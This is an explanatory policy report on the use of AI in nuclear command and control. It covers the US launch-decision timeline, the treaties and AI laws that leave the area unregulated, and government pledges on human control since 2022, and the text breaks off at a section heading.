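# AI in Nuclear Command and Control: The Missing International Rules

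## How a decision to use nuclear weapons is made, and where AI can enter it

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the set of people, procedures, sensors, computers and links by which a state detects a nuclear attack, decides whether to use nuclear weapons and sends orders to its forces. Armed forces are adopting artificial intelligence (AI) for intelligence analysis, planning and communications, and the same tools could work inside NC3 or feed information into it. No treaty limits the use of AI in these roles. Some governments have made non-binding pledges, mostly to leave the decision to launch to humans. Analysts disagree on whether states need a binding rule, a few narrower agreements among the nuclear powers, or no international rule at all.

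Much of that disagreement depends on who does what in a launch decision, in which order, and with how many minutes to do it. The US system is the best documented. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress, cites estimates that it comprises 250 separate ground, space and airborne systems, and a projected cost of $154 billion to sustain and modernise them from 2025 through 2034. Hays (2026) explains in *On the Precipice* that the system's designers have to ensure both that the weapons always work when the president orders their use and that they never work without that order.

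Only the president can give the order. The Congressional Research Service notes in a separate brief on launch authority that neither Congress nor the military can overrule the order. Officers must refuse an illegal order, but doubts about legality would more likely lead to consultation and a changed order than to a refusal.

### A suspected attack, minute by minute

In *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (2019), Bruce Blair, a former launch officer for the US Minuteman missile, reconstructed the US decision sequence for an attack by Russian intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which need about 30 minutes to reach the United States. His schedule is unofficial, so its times are best read as approximate.

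About one minute after launch, infrared satellites detect the plume from the rocket engines. The data go at once to the warning teams at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) in Colorado, to US Strategic Command (STRATCOM) in Nebraska, which runs the nuclear forces, and to the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon. By minute four, the NORAD and STRATCOM teams must report their confidence that a nuclear missile threatens North America: none, medium or high.

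If the answer is medium or high, the president gets a call between minutes four and nine, and staff dial in whichever advisers they can reach. Former officials interviewed for *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) describe a more gradual process, in which staff bring in increasingly senior people and go straight to the president only if the attack looks massive. The STRATCOM commander then briefs the president on the threat, the response options and their consequences. Blair allows one minute for this briefing.

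Ground radars report next, between minutes 10 and 15. These early-warning radars are in Greenland, the United Kingdom, Alaska, California and Massachusetts, and have a range of about 3,000 miles. Their confirmation matters because US practice requires "dual phenomenology", meaning two independent sources that rely on different physics, such as infrared light and radar. On Blair's timetable, the president hears the strike options before the radars report. Knight-Boyle points out that a president under this pressure might order a launch without waiting for their confirmation.

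Deliberation runs from minute 10 to minute 17. A military aide carries the "football", a briefcase with a book of prepared strike plans. Knight-Boyle also lists secure communications equipment among its contents, but the Arms Control Association's *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* says there is none. The president can pick a plan, do nothing, or ask STRATCOM for a new option. Planners can put together a small strike fairly quickly, but lawyers still have to review it, and a crisis leaves no time to plan a strike with hundreds of weapons for entirely new objectives.

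At about minute 17, the president names the chosen option, and the Pentagon command centre checks the president's identity against a code on a card called the "biscuit". The centre then writes an Emergency Action Message of roughly 150 characters, which contains the plan, the launch time, authentication codes and codes that unlock the weapons. Launch crews receive the message by minute 20 and compare its codes with a sealed card from their own safe. Five two-person crews control each squadron of 50 ICBMs, and the launch goes ahead if two of the five crews turn their keys. A submarine launch reportedly takes four people.

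The first US ICBMs leave their silos at about minute 22 and the last at minute 27, when the first Russian warheads land. US submarines start firing at around minute 35. Nobody can recall or disarm either type of missile in flight.

Blair's timetable leaves the president about seven minutes to deliberate. Other estimates range from under ten minutes, in the Congressional Research Service's brief, down to two or three at best, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit security organisation. The estimates differ because they allow different amounts of time for ruling out a false alarm and launching the missiles. Lewis, in *Reframing Nuclear De-Alerting Debate Towards Maximizing Presidential Decision Time*, starts from the launch process, which takes two minutes for ICBMs and twelve for submarine missiles. That leaves at most 28 minutes for ICBMs and 18 for submarine missiles to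 cover everything before the launch process, including detection.

Missiles from submarines near the US coast could arrive in about 15 minutes. In Blair's sequence, the first ICBM launches five minutes after the president's order and the last launches ten minutes after it. To fire before impact, the president would have to give the order between minutes five and ten, when the briefing would ordinarily have barely finished, so the earlier steps would also have to be shortened. In *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*, a study that Congress required, Chambers, Warden and colleagues (2019) regard an attack aimed at the national leadership as the most worrying case for decision time. Blair thought that stealthy cruise missiles launched from submarines offshore would probably reach their targets undetected.

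### Launch on warning

The deadline in this sequence comes from one option, launch on warning, which means firing nuclear weapons after sensors report an attack but before the attacking warheads land. ICBMs sit in fixed silos whose locations an adversary knows, and any still there when the warheads arrive may be destroyed. To launch them before then, the president has to decide early enough to leave time to send the order and fire. Submarines at sea don't create this deadline because an attacker cannot easily find them.

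A state has two slower alternatives. It can wait for the first detonations before firing, or it can absorb the whole attack and retaliate with the weapons that survive, which strategists call riding out. The Nuclear Threat Initiative uses "launch under attack" for firing before impact, while Hays uses it for firing after the first detonations. Hays writes that US plans contain elements of all three approaches and that Washington deliberately keeps adversaries uncertain about which it would follow.

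People have long disagreed about whether to keep launch on warning. The National Security Archive (2019) records that the United States kept its Minuteman force on high alert after the Cold War, and critics have objected ever since that this posture pushes a president towards launching on incomplete information. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Who Can Start Nuclear War* observes that riding out an attack would give leaders more time and lower the risk of retaliating against a false alarm, but would mean accepting a nuclear explosion on US soil. Chambers and colleagues considered giving up prompt launch and advised against it. They argue that an adversary has a harder time planning a first strike against a country that can fire quickly, and that a president might one day need the option. They would rather relieve the pressure on the president with better warning, better-prepared advisers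 and forces that are harder to destroy.

Defenders add that a president can always choose to wait, and would be unlikely to read ambiguous signals as an all-out Russian attack. They are predicting how one person would behave in a situation no president has faced. Their argument is weaker if the signals look unambiguous, which is one reason the quality of warning software matters.

Many nuclear decisions would allow more time than this. A president might have hours or days to consider nuclear use during a regional war or after a limited strike on an ally. The United States has never promised not to use nuclear weapons first. In a slower crisis there is more time to question a computer's output, but also more time for computer-generated analysis to build up in the briefings.

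### The nine nuclear-armed states

Much less is publicly known about other countries' launch procedures than about those of the United States. The warhead numbers below are rounded estimates by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute for January 2025. They cover military stockpiles and exclude retired warheads. Russia and the United States each have more than a thousand of those.

| State | Warheads | Who can order their use |
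|---|---|---|
| Russia | 4,300 | The president. The defence minister and the chief of the general staff also have command briefcases; outsiders are unsure whether either must agree |
| United States | 3,700 | The president alone |
| China | 600 | The top party leadership, presumably through the Central Military Commission, which Xi Jinping chairs |
| France | 290 | The president |
| United Kingdom | 225 | The prime minister, who also leaves sealed instructions with submarine captains in case all communications fail |
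| India | 180 | A political council under the prime minister |
| Pakistan | 170 | The National Command Authority, which the prime minister chairs and in which the military has great weight |
| Israel | 90 | Unknown, since Israel does not acknowledge its arsenal; presumably the prime minister |
| North Korea | 50 | Kim Jong Un, under a law of 2022 |

Only some of these weapons are ready to fire. The United States had 1,419 warheads deployed on 662 missiles and bombers in March 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The New START treaty capped those US forces and their Russian counterparts until 5 February 2026.

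The time available to decide varies between rivalries. Missiles fired between neighbours such as India and Pakistan would arrive within minutes, so under a policy of launching on warning, their leaders would have even less time than an American president has. A state that plans to absorb an attack before retaliating has less need for speed and less reason to automate.

### Three kinds of software

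Computers have been used in nuclear warning since the 1950s, when the US air-defence network SAGE began processing radar data. The Ballistic Missile Early Warning System's radars later filtered cluttered returns automatically, and by the 1970s satellites were detecting missile plumes by their infrared signature. Such systems are mostly fixed-rule automation, in which the machine applies rules written by engineers and people can later trace why an alarm went off. They can still fail badly when something happens that the engineers did not foresee.

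Machine learning replaces hand-written rules with training, which adjusts a model's internal numbers until its outputs fit a large set of examples, such as images that analysts have labelled. The US military's Project Maven, which began in 2017, uses the technique to find objects in surveillance data. Machine learning often works better than hand-written rules on messy inputs, but it is hard to work out why a model produced a given output, and performance can drop on cases unlike the training examples. The second limitation is awkward for nuclear warning because no one has sensor records of a real large-scale nuclear attack, so developers would have to train on missile tests, ordinary launches and simulations.

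Large language models are machine-learning systems trained on enormous quantities of text to predict what comes next. They can summarise reports, draft options or play an adversary in a war game, but they also produce fluent statements that are false. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025), a retired general who directed the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, judged even the most advanced models too brittle, skewed and opaque for intelligence analysis that supports nuclear decisions. Models have improved quickly since he wrote this in September 2025, but commanders may still be unable to inspect the reasoning of a more accurate model. Shanahan worried even more about AI agents, programs that carry out a series of actions across networks without a person approving each one.

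### Where AI could enter the chain

An AI system's role in the chain matters as much as how it works. It can decide, inform or execute. It decides when its output settles whether weapons are used and no person makes that choice. It informs when people make the choice with its output in front of them, and it executes when it carries out steps that follow from a choice people have made. Most plausible uses fall under informing.

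Sensor analysis is the earliest stage at which AI can enter the decision. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command* predicts that AI will first take on a larger role in early-warning sensors and decision support. Better software could distinguish missiles from space debris or sunlight reflecting off clouds, giving a president a firmer assessment sooner. But an error at this stage passes to everyone later in the process, and at minute four they have little else to check it against.

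Intelligence fusion combines satellite, radar and other reporting into one picture. Using two sensors protects against error because they fail independently, but if one AI model interprets both, a flaw in that model could corrupt both readings at once. According to Hays, the military is also adding many cheaper satellites that have not passed nuclear certification, and it must decide how much weight to give their data.

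Decision-support tools could model how an adversary might respond or identify options that advisers have missed. The Heritage Foundation's *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons* recommends that the Pentagon use language models to study escalation pathways. Doing this in peacetime, as preparation, carries modest risk. Hays rates the same kind of tool as high risk in a crisis if people under time pressure treat its recommendations as authoritative.

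Planning happens long before a crisis. Staff match weapons to targets and keep the prepared options up to date. AI could speed up that work and the drafting of new options on request, but a mistake might remain in the president's book for months. Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, sees opportunities in planning and in predictive maintenance, where software estimates which part will fail next. Of these uses, maintenance is the furthest from the decision and probably the least contentious.

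In communications and cyber defence, AI could spot jamming or an intrusion and reroute messages faster than human operators. Hays puts automatic rerouting at medium risk because it might accidentally cut key people out of a conference. The Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* describes another danger, that a state whose nuclear and conventional command systems share networks may mistake a cyberattack on the conventional side for an attack on its nuclear forces.

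Execution covers everything after the president's order, from formatting the message to unlocking the weapon. Software could check codes or flag an irregular command. People also make mistakes at this stage. Blair knew of an exercise in which STRATCOM retransmitted a practice launch order as a real one. But Hays notes that the electronic locks on US weapons slow the process on purpose, and software built for speed would work against them. Automation at this stage is an old idea. Russia's Perimeter, for example, is a Cold War system for getting a launch order through if the leadership is dead.

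AI can also influence a nuclear decision from outside NC3. In 2025 Shanahan saw no evidence that any nuclear-armed state intended to put AI directly into NC3 or its formal decision procedures, but he thought AI would almost certainly enter neighbouring systems. An analyst might use a language model to answer a conventional military question, and the answer might pass through two or three reports into a nuclear briefing. The president would then rely on AI without knowing it. Shanahan wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options.

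The line between informing a decision and making it is therefore not sharp. Suppose a warning model indicates an attack with high confidence, and the president has seven minutes and no independent way to check it. The president still makes the decision, but bases it mostly on the model's output.

Two common phrases describe a person's role in an automated system. With a human in the loop, the system cannot take a given action until a person approves or performs it. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. Having a human on the loop offers little protection at the moment of launch, because nobody can recall a ballistic missile.

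The Biden administration's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review committed the United States to keeping a human in the loop for all actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. This commitment covers warning of an attack and transmitting the order, as well as the order itself. It does not specify what the person in the loop must do at each point, or whether an officer who accepts a machine's assessment without seeing the underlying data would count as being in the loop.

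## What nuclear agreements and AI rules cover, and why neither reaches nuclear command

The 2022 commitment to keep a human in the loop is US policy, and a president can change it without asking any other government. International law offers little protection if that happens. Between 1963 and 1988, Washington and Moscow concluded a series of agreements to stop a nuclear war from starting by mistake, and a few other pairs of nuclear-armed states have copied parts of them. Of the existing international rules, these agreements come closest to regulating NC3. The better-known nuclear treaties deal with the weapons themselves, and the new laws on AI exempt defence.

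### Agreements against accidental war

| Agreement | Parties | Main duty | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline memorandum, 1963 | United States, Soviet Union (now Russia) | Keep a direct link between the capitals working and deliver messages promptly to the head of government | In force, with later upgrades |
| Agreement on accidental war, 1971 | United States, Russia | Maintain safeguards against accidental or unauthorised use; notify the other side of dangerous incidents | In force, no end date |
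| Agreement on the Prevention of Nuclear War, 1973 | United States, Russia | Avoid situations that could lead to nuclear war; consult urgently if one arises | In force, no end date |
| Risk reduction centres, 1987 | United States, Russia | Run a centre in each capital to exchange notifications | In force |
| Launch notification, 1988 | United States, Russia | Give at least 24 hours' notice of any launch of an ICBM or a submarine-launched ballistic missile | In force; Russia said in 2023 that it would keep to it |
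| Missile test notification, 2005 | India, Pakistan | Give at least three days' notice of ballistic missile tests | In force, as far as is known |
| Nuclear accidents, 2007 | India, Pakistan | Maintain safeguards against nuclear weapon accidents; report any that could cause fallout or war | Extended for five years in 2012 and 2017; later status unclear |
| Launch notification, 2009 | China, Russia | Notify each other of certain ballistic missile and space launches | Extended for ten years in 2020 |

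Most of these duties concern messages between governments. The hotline followed the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. Atomic Archive's *Hot Line Agreement (1963)* describes a working paper from that December in which the United States proposed an emergency link between capitals and considered it unnecessary to specify in advance when to use it. A president who doubts a warning can use the link to ask Moscow about it, but is not required to.

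The Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War, signed on 30 September 1971, is different because one article covers what each state does inside its own nuclear forces. It came out of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT). According to the U.S. Department of State's *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War*, both delegations worried that a technical malfunction, a human error, a misread incident or an unauthorised act could start a war. The delegations set up two working groups, one on exchanging information after a nuclear incident and one on improving the hotline.

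Article 1 obliges each party "to maintain and to improve, as it deems necessary," its existing organisational and technical arrangements against accidental or unauthorised use of its nuclear weapons. This may be the nearest thing in international law to a duty on NC3. The locks, sealed codes and two-person crews described above are arrangements of this kind, and a government that replaced one of them with unreliable software could be accused of failing to maintain them.

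How much a state would have to explain depends on the words "as it deems necessary". If they apply to the whole duty, each government decides what safeguards it needs, and another state could almost never prove a breach. A summary on the Federation of American Scientists website follows this reading, describing a pledge to take the measures that "each considers necessary". But the words come right after "to improve", so a lawyer could argue that only improvement is optional and that each side must at least keep the safeguards it has. On that reading, a state could add AI to its command system but could not remove an existing check to make room for it.

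Article 1 also covers only "accidental or unauthorized" use, such as a launch caused by a short circuit or carried out by a rogue crew. The error people fear most from AI in early warning is that a computer wrongly reports an attack and a president orders a launch in response. Article 1 probably does not cover that case, because the order would be deliberate and, under US rules, lawful.

Article 3 comes closer, requiring the parties to notify each other immediately if their warning systems detect unidentified objects or show signs of interference, whenever this could create a risk of nuclear war. The duty applies whatever software made the detection. It would be hard to carry out in the few minutes a president may have to decide, and the agreement does not require anyone to wait for a reply. Other articles cover a possible accidental detonation, planned missile launches towards the other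 party, and unexplained incidents, during which each side must act to reduce the chance of being misread.

The agreement has no inspections and no court, but Article 7 provides for consultations on how the parties carry it out and on possible amendments, "as mutually agreed". Washington and Moscow could therefore discuss AI in NC3 under a treaty they already have, if both wanted to.

Other states have accepted the same kind of duty. France did so in an exchange of letters with the Soviet Union on 16 July 1976, reprinted as *France-Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1977), and the United Kingdom signed a similar agreement with Moscow in 1977. The 2007 agreement between India and Pakistan closely follows the 1971 wording. China, Israel and North Korea have no known agreement of this kind. China's launch notification agreement with Russia covers missile flights, not safeguards.

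The remaining US–Soviet agreements add little on command. In the 1973 agreement, the two sides undertook to conduct their foreign policy so as to avoid confrontations that could turn nuclear. Alpha History's *Agreement on the Prevention of Nuclear War (1973)* notes that it contains few specifics, and Henry Kissinger, who negotiated it for Washington, doubted that it had been worth the effort. The 1987 centres and the 1988 notifications are more practical because they reduce the number of unexplained launches that human analysts and warning software have to interpret. The preamble of the 1988 agreement, reprinted by Russian Life (2009), reaffirms the parties' obligations under the 1971 agreement.

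### Treaties that limit the weapons

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, has 191 parties. Its five recognised nuclear-weapon states promise not to transfer nuclear weapons or help others to acquire them, and the other parties promise not to acquire them. All parties agree to pursue negotiations on disarmament. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. The treaty does not cover how a nuclear-weapon state decides to use its weapons.

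New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and let each side inspect the other's bases. When it expired in February 2026, no legally binding, verifiable agreement remained between the nuclear-weapon states on the size or deployment of their arsenals, as twelve governments pointed out in a working paper published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026). Pugwash (2026), a scientists' disarmament organisation, also lists the loss of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 and the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 2019. These losses were serious, but they did not create the gap on AI. While New START was in force, either government could have handed its launch decisions to a computer without exceeding any of the treaty's limits.

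The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (the ban treaty) forbids its parties to possess, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons, so a state that complied would have none for AI to help command. By 10 October 2025 it had 74 parties, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026). None of them has nuclear weapons, and the treaty does not bind states that have not joined.

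International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, applies to nuclear weapons. Attackers must distinguish military targets from civilians, must not cause civilian harm excessive in relation to the military gain, and must take precautions, including checking the target. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) finds it extremely doubtful that anyone could use nuclear weapons within these rules. The International Court of Justice advised in 1996 that their use would generally be unlawful, but could not decide whether it would be unlawful in an extreme case in which a state's survival was at stake.

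Humanitarian law is poorly suited to regulating nuclear decision-making because it applies to the strike itself, and careful human deliberation does not make a strike on a civilian population lawful. In *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, Su, Chernavskikh and Wan (2025) observe that a rule requiring AI in nuclear forces to comply with humanitarian law might be redundant, since it is hard to imagine a lawful nuclear strike. They see more use in agreed limits on how far states may integrate AI into nuclear forces.

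### AI at the 2026 NPT Review Conference

NPT members meet roughly every five years to review the treaty and try to adopt a final document by consensus. The document does not amend the treaty, but governments treat it as a political commitment. The 2022 draft mentioned technology 27 times, but King's College London found that only one mention concerned technology's effect on nuclear risk or disarmament. That line would have committed the nuclear-weapon states to understand and minimise the vulnerabilities that new technologies create. Russia blocked the document, mainly because of its language on Ukraine.

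The 2026 conference began with stronger text. On 6 May its president, the Vietnamese ambassador Do Hung Viet, circulated a first draft that called for effective human control over nuclear weapons at all times. The Arms Control Association's *Crosswinds Swirl Around 11th NPT RevCon in Week Two* (2026) reported that many delegations supported this, and that several thought the draft did too little about AI in NC3 and should require the nuclear-weapon states to ensure human control over decisions on nuclear use. A later version, Rev. 2, called for "full and effective" human control and for steps to reduce the risks from AI.

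By 21 May, the draft no longer contained any of this. In *One Day To Go*, Elbahtimy (2026) compared Rev. 2 with the draft that replaced it and found that the later text made only a general reference to discussing the "risks and benefits" of emerging technologies. The same revision removed a request to keep nuclear forces at the "lowest feasible levels of alert". The nuclear-weapon states now had only to "explore voluntary measures" to reduce risk.

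Russia had objected to the human-control text as unnecessary, according to *The NPT's Ownership Crisis* (Sethi and Samudra, 2026). The text's supporters included the Non-Aligned Movement, Indonesia, Mexico, Switzerland and South Korea. InDepthNews reported that Russia was the only state to oppose it in the earlier drafts. There is little evidence for Sethi and Samudra's conclusion that the nuclear-armed states as a group want to keep the issue open as a bargaining chip. France, the United Kingdom and the United States had themselves proposed human-control wording at the 2022 conference, and Viet was cutting the whole document from 93 operative paragraphs to 45. Under a consensus rule, Russia's objection alone could have been enough to keep the text out.

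The deletion had no practical effect, because the conference closed on 22 May without adopting anything. Viet told reporters that he had not put the draft to a decision because he understood there was no consensus. He named a sentence about Iran as a very important reason, according to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026). The document would probably have failed even with the AI text in it. This was the third review conference in a row to end without an agreed document, and the Arms Control Association's *Emerging Technologies and the NPT* (2026) concluded that the conference had failed to address the connection between AI and nuclear weapons.

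### AI rules stop at defence

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is the most extensive binding law on AI. It bans some uses and sets requirements for others it classes as high-risk. Article 2 excludes AI systems that are placed on the market, put into service or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a public body or a private company runs them. France, the only EU member with nuclear weapons, can therefore put AI into its NC3 without regard to the Act. A company that sells a general-purpose model in Europe still has duties under the Act even if an army is one of its customers, but those duties do not govern what the army does with the model.

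The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, opened for signature in September 2024, is the first international treaty on AI. It is a human rights treaty, and its signatories include the United States, the United Kingdom and Israel. Article 3 excludes matters of national defence from its scope.

The one negotiation that deals with AI in weapons takes place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980s treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers and incendiary weapons. Since 2017 a group of government experts has discussed autonomous weapons, which, once activated, can identify, select and attack targets without human intervention. The group's mandate for 2024 to 2026 is to draft, by consensus, elements of an instrument that may or may not be legally binding. In *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026)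 report growing support for prohibiting autonomous weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law and restricting the rest. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft text. Others considered existing law sufficient. Delegates were still working through the draft at the March 2026 session (Varella, 2026, *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*).

Even a successful outcome might not affect nuclear command, because a model used to warn a president that an attack is under way does not select and engage targets. Some governments have also tried to keep missiles out of the definition. For example, India, Japan and Singapore want it to cover only systems that identify targets as well as select and attack them, because looser wording could include guided missiles.

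The group also disagrees about whether existing law requires human control, and this dispute could matter more for nuclear weapons than the definition does. The current draft uses the phrase "context-appropriate human control and judgment". Austria, the ICRC and Pakistan, which has nuclear weapons, argue that humanitarian law already requires such control implicitly. The United States regards it as useful guidance, not an existing legal requirement. Humanitarian law covers all weapons, so if the first view prevailed, a lawyer could argue that nuclear weapons need human control too. No government appears to have made that argument.

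### A worked example

Suppose a nuclear-armed state installs a machine-learning model in its command centre. The model combines satellite and radar data, estimates how likely it is that a nuclear attack is under way, and recommends a strike option. The president still has to give the order. Has the state broken any rule by installing it?

The hotline memorandum, the risk reduction centres and the launch notification agreements do not restrict AI in nuclear command, because a state that adopts it can still send messages and announce its tests. The 1973 Agreement on the Prevention of Nuclear War covers how a state acts towards other countries, and new software in a command centre does not by itself threaten any of them.

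The other government's best argument comes from the 1971 agreement if the state is the United States or Russia. If the model replaced a team of officers who used to compare the satellite and radar reports independently, the other government could claim that the state had failed to maintain an existing safeguard. The state would probably win the argument by replying that it considers the model an improvement, and that a launch ordered by the president is neither accidental nor unauthorised. The complaint might never arise, since the other government is unlikely to know what software is in use. A clearer breach could come later, if the model flagged unidentified objects that threatened to set off a war and nobody notified the other side as Article 3 requires.

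The NPT forbids a nuclear-weapon state to transfer control over its weapons to "any recipient whatsoever". The drafters had other states, organisations and people in mind, though the wording could arguably include a machine. In this example, the president keeps control anyway. New START has expired, and it would not have applied even while it was in force. The ban treaty prohibits having nuclear weapons at all, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

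Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions could apply humanitarian law before any launch, because it requires states to check whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would be lawful. The United States, India, Israel and Pakistan are not parties to the protocol. France and the United Kingdom are, but they declared when they joined that its rules apply only to conventional weapons. The remaining nuclear-armed states, China, Russia and North Korea, could dispute that a warning model is a means of warfare, and they would conduct any review themselves, in private. If the president launched on a false alarm, the strike would violate the UN Charter's ban on the use of force and, almost certainly, humanitarian law, even without a rule about software.

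The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) has no protocol on autonomous weapons that the state could breach. The EU AI Act could apply only to France, the one nuclear-armed EU member, and it excludes the system. The Council of Europe's AI convention excludes it too. The state has therefore broken no clear rule.

If the model launched the missiles itself once its estimate passed a set threshold, without a decision by the president, the argument based on the 1971 agreement would be much stronger. A launch caused by a faulty model would be an accident in the ordinary sense, and the state would have given up its most important safeguard. The state could still say that the president had authorised such launches in advance. Perimeter, which the Soviet Union brought into service in the 1980s while the agreement was in force, is a partial precedent, and the United States is not known to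 have called it a breach. The precedent is weak because the system was secret at the time and by most accounts left the final step to officers in a bunker. But even for a fully automatic launch, the case depends on how a sentence from 1971 is interpreted, because no treaty in force among nuclear-armed states explicitly forbids such a launch.

### How the gap arose

Nuclear arms control developed around things that outsiders could count or detect. Satellites can photograph silos and submarines, seismometers can pick up test explosions, and inspectors can weigh uranium. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty did regulate one part of a warning system. It allowed new early-warning radars only on the edges of a country's territory, facing outwards, because a radar in the interior could help guide a missile defence. When the Soviet Union built one near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, US satellites detected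 it, and in 1989 Moscow admitted the violation. The United States could check compliance because a radar is a large building whose location is visible from space, but the software that interprets a radar's signals has no comparable outward sign.

Governments also had reasons to keep decision procedures out of treaties. Publishing a procedure would reduce the uncertainty that Washington maintains about when it would use nuclear weapons, and would help an attacker identify which step to disrupt. No treaty specifies who may order a nuclear strike, how many people must agree to it, or whether a state may launch on warning. The absence of a rule on AI is thus part of an older gap in treaty law on how nuclear-armed states decide to strike. The 1971 negotiators came closest to filling that gap, but they left each government to judge its own safeguards.

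The exemptions in AI law have a separate origin. EU member states kept control of national security when they wrote the Union's treaties, and the Council of Europe's founding statute of 1949 excluded national defence from its remit. Lawmakers in both bodies worked within those limits, which wider membership would not have changed. The AI Act's preamble adds that public international law is the more appropriate framework for military AI, but that law has no rule on AI in nuclear command.

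Diplomats who work on military AI have given priority to issues other than nuclear command. The Arms Control Association (2026) reported that the UN's 2026 exchanges on military AI in Geneva were mostly about conventional operations, although some participants warned about nuclear command and many insisted that people must decide on nuclear use. Su and colleagues found in March 2025 that states had addressed AI in nuclear forces only as part of wider talks on AI or nuclear weapons. The NPT review came closest to addressing the issue in 2026, but four of the nine nuclear-armed states do not take part in the treaty, and any of the other five can block a text.

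## Pledges, votes and talks on human control since 2022

Governments have made more progress on AI and nuclear weapons outside the NPT's consensus procedure than inside it. Some nuclear-armed states have made pledges in small groups, the UN General Assembly has passed a resolution by majority vote, and leaders have raised the subject at summits. None of the results is legally binding. They also differ on whether people must control only the decision to use nuclear weapons or also the warnings that precede it and the orders that follow.

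### The 2022 joint pledge and its later versions

The United States, the United Kingdom and France made the first joint pledge in a working paper for the NPT review conference, dated 29 July 2022. They promised to keep people in control of and involved in "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on nuclear use, and described this as long-standing policy. The US Nuclear Posture Review, published that October, used much the same wording, so its pledge also extends from early warning to the launch order.

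The three governments did not define "critical", so each can decide for itself which actions count. An officer confirming a missile warning is presumably taking a critical action, but it is harder to say the same of software that filters a radar return several steps earlier, even though its mistakes could reach the president.

Russia and China did not join. The United States later urged all five NPT nuclear-weapon states to make the same commitment, but talks never began because of the conflict over Ukraine, according to *Нельзя доверять интеллекту*, a report in the Russian newspaper Kommersant.

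The United States also tried to get other governments to adopt the wording. In February 2023 it published a first version of the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a list of good practices for armed forces. That version repeated the 2022 sentence on nuclear weapons almost word for word, but the final version, released in November 2023, left it out. One possible reason is that most of the governments the United States hoped to win over have no nuclear weapons, so the sentence would not have applied to them.

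The final declaration does call for senior officials to oversee military AI with "high-consequence applications", and a nuclear-armed state that endorsed it could hardly deny that nuclear command is one of those. But this oversight is a weaker safeguard than the deleted sentence, because an official can oversee the development of a warning system without anyone checking its output during an attack. More than 50 states have endorsed the declaration, including the United States, the United Kingdom and France, but China and Russia have not.

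The 2022 wording on nuclear weapons was taken up again in September 2024 in Seoul, at the second summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), a series the Netherlands and South Korea started in 2023. The summit's Blueprint for Action describes human control and involvement in informing and executing nuclear decisions as especially crucial. About 60 governments endorsed it, including the United States, the United Kingdom and France. China attended but did not endorse it, and the organisers did not invite Russia. The blueprint gave the 2022 wording much broader political support, but most of the new supporters had no nuclear forces.

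Support fell at the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Only 35 of the 85 governments present endorsed the final document. France and the United Kingdom did, but the United States and China did not. Declining to endorse a broad document on military AI does not withdraw the 2022 pledge, but it leaves the US position less certain than the French and British ones.

### The Biden–Xi statement

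China made its first commitment on human control in November 2024. Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Will Vow to Ban AI in Nuclear Weapons, Drones* had relayed a report in the *South China Morning Post*, a Hong Kong newspaper, that Presidents Biden and Xi would ban AI from the control and deployment of nuclear weapons at their November 2023 meeting near San Francisco. They announced no such ban and agreed only that their governments would hold talks on AI.

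Those talks opened in Geneva in May 2024, but Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* noted that they were not believed to have touched on nuclear decisions. In July China broke off separate arms control consultations in protest at US arms sales to Taiwan. An agreement on anything nuclear therefore looked unlikely when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Biden had about two months left in office.

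Each government published its own account of the meeting, which lasted about two hours. The presidents did not sign a joint document. The White House said the leaders affirmed the need to keep humans in control of "the decision to use nuclear weapons". The Chinese foreign ministry reported the same point in a passage on international AI cooperation. Kommersant called the result an oral agreement. The two accounts match closely, so neither government could easily deny the basic commitment. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said it was the first time the two countries had made a statement together on AI and nuclear doctrine, and that he hoped more would follow.

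The Biden–Xi statement is much narrower than the 2022 pledge because it covers only "the decision", not the actions that inform or execute it. A state could install the warning model in the earlier example without contradicting the statement, because the president would still give the order. Under the 2022 wording, other governments would at least have grounds to ask whether people still controlled the warning assessment.

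The statement does not specify how much time or information the decision-maker should have. The presidents arranged no follow-up talks, no exchange of information about AI in their forces, and no way to check compliance. They affirmed a need, which is weaker than promising to act, and neither could commit a successor. The statement still has some value because it is the only one of these commitments on human control that China has made jointly with another nuclear-armed state. Russia, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea are party to neither the 2022 pledge nor the Biden–Xi statement.

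### Resolution 80/23, paragraph by paragraph

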